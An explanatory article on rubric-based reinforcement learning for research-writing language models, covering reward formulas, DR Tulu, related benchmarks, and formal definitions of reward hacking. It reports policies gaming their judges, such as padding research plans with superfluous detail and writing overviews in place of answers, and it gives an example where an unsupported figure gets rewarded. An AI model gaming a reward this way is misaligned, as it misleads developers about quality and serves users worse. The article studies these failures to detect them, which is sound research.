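# Checklist rewards for training AI research writers, and how they are gamed

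## How a checklist becomes a training reward

A checklist reward is a training signal for language models on tasks with no single right answer. A person, or more often a model, lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain and what it should avoid. A grading model marks each item as met or not met, and the language model is trained to increase the weighted total. Early work applied the method to medical questions, science questions and everyday chat requests. Developers now also use it for systems that write long research reports.

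A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gets most of its knowledge from predicting a very large body of existing text. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model writes several answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model doesn't need a perfect answer to copy. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

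A research-writing agent is a language model that searches for sources, reads them and writes a long report with citations. Companies often sell this as "deep research". If someone asks such an agent how large the market for home batteries will be in 2030, it returns several pages of prose, tables and links. To train the agent by reinforcement learning, its developer needs to give each report a numerical score.

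### Exact checks and where they stop

Rewards are easy to compute in mathematics and programming. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had its model put the final answer to a maths problem in a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, covered format. Trained with these rules alone, one of the company's models improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose answers are numbers.

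A market-size report has no single correct answer for a program to check. Two competent analysts will define the market differently and arrive at different figures, and both reports may be useful. A program can count the citations or detect a table, but it can't determine whether the cited page supports the figure beside it or whether a paragraph meant to explain the forecast does so.

The older solution to this problem was a reward model, a neural network that learns from many comparisons between pairs of answers and then gives any new answer a single score. DeepSeek-AI used reward models for general questions but not for mathematics and code, because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training (roughly, the score rises but the quality doesn't). As a precaution on general questions, it matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the 66,000 pairs used to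 train its helpfulness model, so that the model would not simply learn to favour length. It also used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

### The rubric, the judge and the formula

A rubric, or checklist, is a compromise between checking a boxed answer and using a reward model. It is a list of criteria, usually specific to one question, each weighted by importance. A language model, called the judge, marks the answer against each criterion. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for marking with rubrics, describes the resulting rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. That is about right, because anyone can read the criteria but no program can settle whether an answer meets them.

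*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to its judges. The judge receives the question, the answer and all the criteria in one message, and returns a short explanation and a true or false for each criterion. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, except that items after "such as" or "including" are examples, and the answer needs only one. Some criteria describe faults, such as "is overly verbose", and carry negative weights. For those, "true" means that the fault is present.

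Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The score adds the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets to the absolute weights of the faults that it avoids, then divides this total by the sum of all the absolute weights, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, every weight was positive, so the faults contributed nothing to the score.

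In an invented example of how the formula works, a user asks for a report on the size of a market, and the rubric has five criteria. Report A is careful and plain. Report B looks more thorough, but one of its figures does not appear in the source it cites.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the estimates in a table | 2 | no | yes |
| Cites at least five sources | 2 | no | yes |
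| Gives a quantified range | 2 | yes | yes |
| Explains what drives the range | 3 | yes | no |
| States a figure its source does not support | −3 | no | yes |

The absolute weights add up to 12. Report A earns 2 for the range, 3 for the explanation and 3 for avoiding the fault, so it scores 8/12. Report B earns 6 for its table, citations and range. If the judge opens the source and notices the bad figure, B stays at 6/12. If the judge misses it, B wrongly gets the 3 points for avoiding the fault and scores 9/12. If the rubric's author had not thought of the last criterion, the weights would add up to 9, and A would score 5/9 against 6/9 for B.

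### From scores to reinforcement

Most of the work on rubric rewards turns scores into training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier algorithm, PPO, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's average as the expectation. Each answer $i$ in a group of $G$ gets an advantage:

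$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A cap limits how much a shift in any token's probability can count within one update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, while Mahmoud and colleagues sampled 16.

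With only reports A and B in the group, the better score always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap:

| Case | A | B | GRPO reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge misses the bad figure | 8/12 | 9/12 | B |
| Judge catches the bad figure | 8/12 | 6/12 | A |
| Rubric has no negative criterion | 5/9 | 6/9 | B |

The top and bottom rows produce the same training signal under GRPO. Let $S$ be the weights of the good things present minus the weights of the faults the judge finds. The reward is then $(S+N)/T$, where $N$ is the total weight of the negative criteria and $T$ is the total of all absolute weights. $N$ and $T$ are the same for every answer, so GRPO removes $N$ when it subtracts the average reward and $T$ when it divides by the standard deviation. Only $S$ is left, so a negative criterion has no effect on training if the judge never detects the fault it describes.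 In both rows, $S$ is 5 for A and 6 for B.

Whatever its weight, a criterion affects the update only if some sampled answers meet it and others fail it. Both reports give a range, so that criterion adds 2 to each score and doesn't change the difference between them.

Real groups are larger, which matters for report B. For example, a group might also include two thin reports that meet none of the positive criteria but contain no bad figure, so each scores 3/12. If the judge misses B's bad figure, the advantages are about +0.81 for A and +1.17 for B. If the judge catches it, they are about +1.41 and +0.47. Even then, training reinforces B, though less than A, because B scores above the group's average.

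The basic form of GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when B wins, the sentence with the unsupported figure becomes more probable along with the table and the citations.

### Where the method came from

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model gives feedback on answers using the same written principles for every question. The survey describes a constitution as a prior, or a view of what matters before the question is known, and a rubric as that prior adapted to the question. Two papers from July 2025 did much to turn question-specific rubrics into a training reward, using different methods.

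*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. Stronger models wrote the rubrics, given a reference answer for each question, and averaged 7.5 criteria per question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has an essential criterion for recommending about 150 mEq, an important one for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and an optional one for interpreting the base deficit. Additional "pitfall" criteria cover likely mistakes. The paper used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

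The paper compares two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately, and the marks are combined in a weighted sum, as in the formula above. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, with the pitfalls reworded so that avoiding the mistake meets the criterion. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall mark from 1 to 10. The overall mark did better. This is a little awkward for the theory, since the reward is again a single number and nobody can inspect how it was made up. The paper concedes that the weighted sum is easier to interpret and leaves the choice to the practitioner.

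The main baseline was the same judge giving a mark from 1 to 10 with no rubric. The best rubric variant had relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Scale AI, where the work was done, reports a slightly different HealthBench gain in its own summary, 28%, based on a rise from 0.249 to 0.319 on a 1,000-question part of the set. A fixed list of generic criteria used for every question did worse than the question-specific rubrics.

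The HealthBench gain deserves some caution because HealthBench is itself a rubric test, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing. Mahmoud and colleagues later chose the same model as the deliberately weak judge in their experiments. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is stronger evidence because multiple-choice questions have right answers.

A further experiment, with training questions from HealthBench itself, helps to separate what the rubric contributes from what the reference answer contributes:

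| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by humans | 34.8% |

A rubric alone added about eight points, as did a reference answer alone, while a rubric that drew on a reference answer added twelve. Much of a rubric's quality seems to come from the expert knowledge that goes into it. The negative criteria, or pitfalls, made no difference in a separate comparison, where the score was 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that their pitfalls were poor, because writing a good one means guessing how a model will go wrong.

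In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a chatbot to do everything the user asked. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations. For each one, small models of various sizes wrote answers, and a larger model then listed the ways an answer could fail and rated the importance of each item from 0 to 100. On most of the tests, models trained with these checklists did better than models trained with checklists written from the instruction alone.

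The judge scored each checklist item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and these scores were averaged. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains the word "dense", its result was included in the average. The policy was then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The policy generated all the pairs before training began.

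Their baselines included two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same large judge without a checklist. The model being trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and checklist training was the only method that improved it on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, the share of answers that satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 69.5%. The score rose from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench and from 51.3 to 54.6 on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness. The paper's title somewhat overstates the result, since Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and far better on AlpacaEval, another general test (44.8 against 36.2 for checklists). Checklists were more consistent, especially on instructions with many explicit constraints, which research briefs usually have.

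Later results mostly agree. *ARES* (2026) generated 100,000 questions with rubrics from raw documents in ten domains, and found that rubric rewards beat right-or-wrong rewards, most clearly on healthcare and instruction following. *Autorubric* reports a smaller gain in instruction following, from 0.756 to 0.795, measured on the same validation questions used to pick the best version of the model. Its answers also became a third shorter, so rubric training does not always lead to longer answers. According to Shan and Shao, technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that commercial models also use rubric-like criteria, though the documentation is thin.

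### Whether a list is harder to game than a score

Much of the appeal of rubrics is that they should be harder to game. A reward model trained on comparisons picks up whatever features happen to go with the preferred answers. Gunjal and colleagues mention length, formatting quirks and annotator biases. A policy trained against such a model for long enough will drift towards those features, and because the reward is a single number, the developer can't see why it is rising. A criterion such as "explains what drives the range" is narrower, so padding should not satisfy it, and if the score rises, the developer can see which criteria account for the increase. Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues make a similar case against "opaque, monolithic scores" in *Check Your Work*, and Scale AI calls its method "particularly useful against reward hacking".

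One case from Viswanathan and colleagues supports part of this. Asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, a model gave a few Spanish words followed by fragments of other languages and stray symbols. The judge without a checklist gave this answer 100 out of 100. With a checklist item requiring an accurate and complete translation, the same judge gave it 0. But the exact check, a program that tested whether the text was in Spanish, gave it 100, and Skywork, the opaque reward model, gave it 0. In this case, the wording of the judge's question mattered more than whether the reward came from a checklist.

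The two July 2025 papers measured benchmark scores and agreement with preferred answers, but did not measure gaming directly. DPO on pairs from the starting model also gives a policy little chance to find flawed responses that the judge scores highly. Viswanathan and colleagues still found that, in early runs, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. They fixed this by adding a criterion to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that required the answer to address the request directly and without off-topic material. They could repair the reward by writing a sentence, which is a real advantage over a reward model, but they had to notice the problem first.

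The argument is much better at ruling out features unrelated to the rubric, such as length, than features that are on it. Report B's table and five citations are on the rubric, so any judge would be right to credit them. Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, make the general point that training pushes the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, while the rubric only approximates the quality its writer had in mind.

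Their policies, like those in both 2025 papers, wrote fairly short answers without searching. Mahmoud and colleagues capped theirs at 2,000 tokens. A research-writing agent such as DR Tulu, which trains with rubrics that change during training, has to find sources before it can cite them. The judge also has far more text to read, and so more chances to miss a wrong figure.

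## Training report-writing agents with rubrics

Rubrics for research reports are longer than those in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and more of their criteria concern sources and synthesis. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, about 26 per question, without drafts from a model. For each question, one person wrote the criteria, a colleague revised them, and a third person made the final changes. The work took more than 2,800 hours. The writers had strong technical backgrounds and kept to topics they knew, but they weren't specialists in each question's field.

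Some of the criteria restate the request. If a user asks for a comparison of two options and a recommendation, the report has to compare them on relevant traits and recommend one. Other criteria cover what an informed reader would expect even if the user didn't ask for it, such as the side effects or cost of a medical treatment. A synthesis criterion requires that a summary of several renewable-energy studies identify trends across them, and a references criterion requires that a summary of AI research cite key papers and link its claims to them. Weights run from −5 to +5, and criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory.

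When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's agent 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Those scores include half credit for criteria that a report partly meets, and without it they fall to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. Unstated requirements and synthesis accounted for 45–50% of the failures.

Training on model-written criteria may be risky. In a side experiment, a language model expanded the original criteria with qualifiers and examples, and judges' agreement with human markers fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the expanded criteria no longer matched what their writers meant.

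People can't write criteria for tens of thousands of training questions, so developers draw on expert knowledge already in print. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to generate 21,400 questions and 160,000 criteria from survey articles in 75 research fields. For each question, the model writes some criteria from the survey and some from its own knowledge, removes duplicates and keeps the eight it ranks as most important. One question asks how the frequency of terms in a language model's training data affects its numerical reasoning. Its criteria include discussing the correlation between the two, giving examples of experiments on it, and referring to the "performance gap" concept from a named 2022 paper.

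Annotators with PhD-level training judged that 87% of these criteria deserved at least a sentence in an answer. They found fault with 11% of the criteria that the model wrote without the survey, some of which cited papers that don't exist. At publication, Perplexity's agent had the best coverage, at 75%, but it fully met fewer than 11% of the criteria about citing particular papers. Those criteria are harder to meet because an agent has to find a specific 2022 paper before it can refer to the paper's main concept, whereas it can discuss a correlation in one vague sentence.

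Scores have risen since then. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives 79.8% on ResearchRubrics for a system in which several agents plan, research and edit each report, and about 74% for the best of three commercial products. The same system scored only 51.4% on DeepResearch Bench II, and the top score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard is 56.1%. That benchmark has 9,287 criteria for 130 tasks, all based on published review articles. The agent may not consult these articles and gets credit only for rediscovering their findings. Scores are probably lower on this benchmark because finding a particular result is harder than covering a topic.

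### DR Tulu step by step

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained a research-writing agent with rubrics and released the model, data and code. The agent was trained from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and has tools for searching the web, reading pages and searching scientific papers. At each turn it can reason, call a tool or write its final answer, in which it tags claims with supporting snippets.

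Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 16,000 example runs, most of them written by GPT-5. Each run included reasoning, searches and an answer. About 10,000 ended in long answers, and the rest in short answers with known solutions. The developers discarded runs with formatting errors or wrong short answers. This supervised training matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time, and an untrained 8B model rarely searches sensibly.

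Reinforcement learning then used about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. For each question, the procedure works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches for the question and passes the top ten results to a language model, which writes initial criteria from them. These stay on the list throughout training.
2. The policy writes eight answers, each with its own live searches.
3. GPT-4.1 receives the question, the eight answers with their search results, and the current criteria. It writes up to five new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse ones.
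4. GPT-4.1-mini, the training judge, marks every answer on every criterion, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. A program drops each added criterion on which all eight answers have the same mark. It ranks the others by the spread of their marks and keeps at most five.

About 4,000 of the questions came from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and those kept their original rubrics in place of the search-based ones.

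A new positive criterion rewards a strength, or a relevant fact that one of the searches found and the list doesn't yet cover. A negative criterion describes a fault in the current answers, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. The instructions to GPT-4.1 give the example of confusing correlation with causation. They also forbid writing the same criterion in both positive and negative form, and allow an empty list if the existing criteria are good enough.

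The judge's mark $m_k$ on criterion $k$ can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, m_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}$$

ResearchRubrics uses the same formula. It subtracts points for a fault, whereas the formula in the previous section gave points for avoiding one. Report B from the earlier example would score 3/9 if the judge caught its bad figure and 6/9 if not. The two formulas differ only in terms that cancel out under GRPO. Smaller rewards for format, searching and citations supplement the rubric score.

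### What the rubric writer knows

When the policy writes an answer, it has only the search results from that attempt. The rubric writer has the results from all eight attempts, so a fact that only one attempt found can become a criterion for the other seven. It can also compare the answers, which makes it easier to notice when one report explains a conflict between two studies that the others ignore. Shao and colleagues call this "privileged information".

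The extra information has to reach the judge through the criteria, because the judge's instructions contain only the question, the answer and one criterion, not the sources. If a criterion gives the right figure, the judge can compare it with the one in the report. But if it says only that the report should give a figure, the judge has to rely on memory or accept whatever figure the report gives.

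To compare criteria written with and without search, Shao and colleagues classified them as assertive or descriptive. "The response should mention benchmarks A and B" is assertive because it specifies the content. "The response should discuss benchmarks" is descriptive, and a report can meet it with a passing mention or an invented fact. Only 22% of the criteria that a model wrote without searching were assertive, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of the evolving ones. A report could therefore still meet nearly half of the search-based criteria with a passing mention.

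A criterion on which all the answers score the same can't affect a GRPO update, so dropping it saves the work of marking it. Suppose eight reports on home batteries all give a range for the 2030 market, four explain how subsidies affect it, and one warns that the published forecasts define the market in different ways. The standard deviations of the marks for these three criteria are 0, 0.5 and 0.33, so the program drops the criterion for the range and ranks the one for subsidies above the one for the warning. It would do so even if the warning were the most useful sentence in any of the reports, because the ranking measures how evenly a criterion splits the answers, not how important the criterion is.

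Each question comes up about 14 times during training. Later in training, a policy that has stopped making a mistake could also start making it again after the program drops the criterion against it. The rubric writer can write a new criterion, but if all eight answers share the mistake, the new criterion won't separate them and the program will drop it again.

In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues showed that the negative criteria can discourage unwanted answers. They trained the model, without search tools, on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (the technique of giving a language model retrieved documents to work from). The only initial criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper on the technique. Some answers came back as Python code, which a rubric written in advance would be unlikely to forbid. When the criteria could evolve, the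 rubric writer added a penalty for code, and such answers became less common than in a run with the fixed criterion. Because the demonstration used one question and a deliberately thin rubric, it doesn't show how often the method works.

### What the training gained

The main run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU hours. These are the scores on four benchmarks of long answers:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B with search | After supervised training | After RL | Judge |
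|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | 57.2 | 72.3 | 88.3 | Gemini 2.5 |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 5.9 | 38.1 | 52.8 | GPT-4.1 |
| ResearchQA | 46.3 | 68.5 | 75.7 | GPT-4.1-mini |
| DeepResearchBench (general reports) | 18.2 | 39.0 | 45.4 | Gemini 2.5 |
| Average | 31.9 | 53.9 | 65.6 | |

Imitating example runs added 22 points, and reinforcement learning added nearly 12 more. The final average was slightly above OpenAI Deep Research's 64.9, at about a thousandth of the cost per question. However, the scores are not all on the same scale. DeepResearchBench compares each report with a strong reference report, so a score of 50 means the two are equally good.

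In all four benchmarks, language models mark answers against written criteria, much as they did in training. If the policy had learned habits that language models overrate, its scores would rise here too. ResearchQA uses the same judge as the training, GPT-4.1-mini, so a policy that had mostly learned what that judge overrates should have gained most there. It gained 7 points, against nearly 15 on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and a different (though related) model marked the answers. However, ResearchQA had less room for improvement, and different judges may share the same weaknesses. On ScholarQA-CS2, about 11 of the 16 points gained come from its two citation measures, which overlap with DR Tulu's citation reward.

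Shao and colleagues also tested a version of their model from early in reinforcement learning on three sets of short factual questions with known answers. Its average accuracy was 61.3%, up from 58.0% after supervised training. Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, a test of navigating websites, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 39.0%. Reinforcement learning had used no short questions, and a polished style doesn't help much when the answer is a name or a date, so the model had probably become better at finding information. These results don't show whether its long reports became more readable or reliable.

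An outside test found somewhat lower scores. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran DR Tulu with their own search tools and measured 72.9 on ResearchQA and 42.9 on DeepResearchBench. On ResearchRubrics, with no credit for partly met criteria, DR Tulu scored 45.8 and plain Qwen3-8B scored 33.0.

They then trained an 8B agent on questions and rubrics from the DeepRubric dataset. Their results separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitation. On ResearchRubrics, the agent scored 40.9 after supervised training, 46.8 after reinforcement learning with ordinary GRPO, and 50.3 with Dr.Credit, which also gives each search credit for any new evidence it contributes towards a criterion. Training on rubrics therefore improved the agent's scores on criteria that people had written independently.

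The same agent scored 79.8 on ResearchQA, higher than any of the much larger 2026 models tested with the same tools. On ResearchRubrics, whose criteria were written by people, it trailed several of them. Kimi K3 scored 58.0, GPT-5.6-luna 56.6 and Opus 4.8 51.5. One possible reason is that models wrote both the training criteria and ResearchQA's criteria from source documents, so the agent's training resembled that test. The two benchmarks also differ in subject matter, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. A developer who looked only at ResearchQA would conclude that an 8B agent had overtaken the largest models, but the ResearchRubrics scores don't support that conclusion.

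### Which parts of the method matter

To test whether searching for the initial criteria was worthwhile, Shao and colleagues trained three versions for 500 steps with fixed rubrics. The first used the same general criteria for every question (comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factual accuracy and coherence). The second used question-specific criteria that a model wrote without search, and the third used search-based criteria.

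| Criteria | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Without search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Search-based criteria had the highest average score, though the differences were modest. Nearly all the improvement was on ScholarQA-CS2, and these runs used only questions about scientific literature. On the other three benchmarks taken together, scores fell by more than two points with either general criteria or criteria written without search, and by about half a point with search-based criteria. Over this short run, the main benefit of search was avoiding most of the loss on those three benchmarks.

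Removing the evolving criteria and keeping only the initial search-based ones lowered the average score on three of the benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training went on. The evolving criteria therefore bring a real but fairly small improvement, and they require GPT-4.1 to read eight answers and their search results for every question at every step. When the finished agent was evaluated again, its HealthBench score rose from 52.8 to 54.0 and its ScholarQA-CS2 score fell from 88.3 to 87.2, so a one-point difference on a single benchmark means little.

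Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which the policy had started, and used it to mark the answers and write the evolving criteria. From a starting average of 53.9, the policy reached 58.3 after 1,000 steps with Qwen3-8B and 59.6 with the GPT models. So most of the gain didn't depend on a judge more capable than the policy. The result also complicates the case for privileged information, because Qwen3-8B couldn't fit the search results into its input and wrote its criteria from the final answers alone. The experiment doesn't establish that a weak judge is safe, because it compared benchmark averages and didn't count how often either judge gave credit in error.

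Shao and colleagues note that the models with the highest training reward did not necessarily have the highest benchmark scores. In the clearest case, a policy that skipped the initial supervised training earned more reward and made many more tool calls than one that had it, but did far worse on the benchmarks.

They offer several explanations. The benchmark criteria may test qualities that the training criteria rarely mention. The policy may have learned to satisfy GPT-4.1-mini in particular, which would be reward hacking. Or, if all eight answers are poor, the judge may choose between them on irrelevant features. With evolving criteria, each run also generates its own list, so rewards aren't on a common scale across runs. Still, among runs from the same starting model, higher reward usually went with better benchmark scores. Training reward is therefore some guide to progress within a run,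 but a poor way to choose between runs.

### Research plans and human experts

The DR Tulu scores all come from automatic marking. The best evidence from human readers comes from a related task, writing research plans. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to do this in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. The task is simpler than writing a full report, because the plans are at most 750 words and the model doesn't search.

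They took both the questions and the rubrics from published papers. A language model read each paper and described the problem its researchers had faced, without revealing their solution. It then listed 15 features that a good plan would need, and another model cut the list to ten. In one example, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models use to operate software tools. Some of the criteria repeat stated constraints, such as full automation, while others come from what the researchers did, such as making sure the system explores a diverse range of uses. The policy never receives the criteria.

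The grader was a frozen copy of the 30-billion-parameter model from before training. It had the rubric and a reference solution, which gave it an information advantage over the policy, as DR Tulu's rubric writer had. For each criterion, it looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed any violations of seven general guidelines, covering problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and excessive cost. The plan got credit for a criterion only if the grader found no violations. Models of this size were too lenient when they graded directly, so the instructions required the grader to list the plan's weaknesses first.

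Both the paper-specific criteria and the general guidelines helped. In tests with a smaller policy, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that plans met 29.7% of the criteria after training with the full method, compared with 20.9% without the paper-specific criteria and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Supervised training, which had helped DR Tulu considerably, reduced the share of criteria met from 12.0% to 3.4%. This may be because the model imitated vague summaries of papers, whereas DR Tulu had imitated full research runs, mostly by GPT-5.

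Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. The average mark rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, which is a less dramatic way to describe the same result. They also rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. Their answers to more specific questions were mixed:

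| Which plan is better on this point? | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is better evidence than a higher rubric score, because the experts could prefer either plan for reasons that weren't on any list. It shows that training on a rubric can produce plans that specialists find more useful overall, but it also shows a drawback that wasn't visible in the training reward. Although the guidelines covered feasibility, including cost and effort, the grader judged that the plans were becoming more efficient as training went on, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they were becoming less efficient.

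The two models' overall scores also diverged. Both rose at first, but after about 120 steps the scores from the policy's own grader kept rising and Claude Sonnet 4's did not keep pace. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have fooled the weaker grader. They used the policy from step 100 for their main results. A stronger model is still not a substitute for the experts. When a panel of three leading models compared the same pairs of plans, its agreement with the experts was only 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

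## What counts as gaming a checklist

In the research-plan experiment by Goel and colleagues, the training grader's marks kept rising after step 120, and Claude Sonnet 4's marks did not keep pace. This gap suggests gaming but doesn't prove it, because either model could have marked the plans wrongly. A definition of gaming therefore has to refer to how good the plans actually were.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum:

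$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality. $B$ is the judge's bias, meaning the credit it gives for such things as length, flattery or an answer's praise of itself, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Gaming occurs when, as training time $t$ passes,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B] > 0 \quad\text{while}\quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}] \le 0$$

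Gaming means that the average credit from bias, $B$, rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls. This definition covers a trend over a training run, so one bad report isn't gaming, and it doesn't require intent. A constant bias, such as one extra point for every report, is harmless because $B$ doesn't rise and GRPO removes the extra point when it subtracts the group's average.

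The definition is also rather lenient. A run doesn't count as gaming if quality and bias both rise, even if nine-tenths of the increase in score comes from bias.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$, as Wang, Hao and colleagues acknowledge. (In their experiments they add a known bias to a judge and use the score without it as a stand-in for quality.) For checklists, it also helps to divide $B$ in two. Let $C$ be the score from a judge that applied the rubric without a single mistake. Then, by simple arithmetic,

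$$J = r_{\text{true}} + (C - r_{\text{true}}) + (J - C)$$

The term $J - C$ is judge error, including noise, and $C - r_{\text{true}}$ is the rubric gap. A better judge reduces only the judge error, and the developer has to change the criteria to reduce the rubric gap. Re-marking the reports with a stronger reference judge and the same rubric can therefore expose judge error but not a rubric gap.

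### Stricter and looser definitions

An older definition applies to the reward itself, before any training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A language model is a stochastic policy, meaning it gives each possible answer some probability. Over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or the proxy is the true reward on another scale.

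The result covers even proxies that rank every answer correctly. Suppose a model can write three reports on the size of a market: the careful report A and the flawed report B from the earlier example, or a thin one. The judge catches B's bad figure. The quality marks are made up for illustration.

| Report | Judge's score (of 12) | True quality (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A, careful and plain | 8 | 8 |
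| B, with an unsupported figure | 6 | 3 |
| Thin | 3 | 1 |

Score and quality put the answers in the same order. But a policy that writes A half the time and the thin report half the time averages 5.5 for score and 4.5 for quality, while a policy that always writes B averages 6 and 3. Moving from the mixture to B therefore raises the score and lowers the quality. This can happen because expected reward is linear in how often each answer occurs, and for nearly any two different linear functions, some change in the mixture raises one and lowers the other. If each policy had to give one fixed answer, this rubric would be unhackable, and Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist for deterministic policies.

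By this standard every practical rubric is hackable, which is worth knowing but doesn't help a developer decide whether a particular run has gone wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) calls the standard too restrictive. It considers only proxies that correlate with true reward on the answers of a reference policy, such as the model before training. That rules out silly cases. Training a model on the negative of the true reward would make it worse, but nobody would call that gaming, since the reward was never a plausible proxy. The definition also sets a threshold, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes out as

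$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The left side is the expected true reward of the policy that maximises the proxy, and the right side is that of the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if maximising it leaves the model with a lower expected true reward than it had at the start.

Suppose quality starts at 50 in a training run, peaks at 60 at step 300, and falls to 55 by step 600, when the judge's score is highest. This isn't gaming under the threshold definition, because 55 is still above 50. Under the definition by Wang, Hao and colleagues, gaming began at step 300 if credit from bias kept rising after that. Their definition is more useful for training a report writer, because the developer would want the model from step 300.

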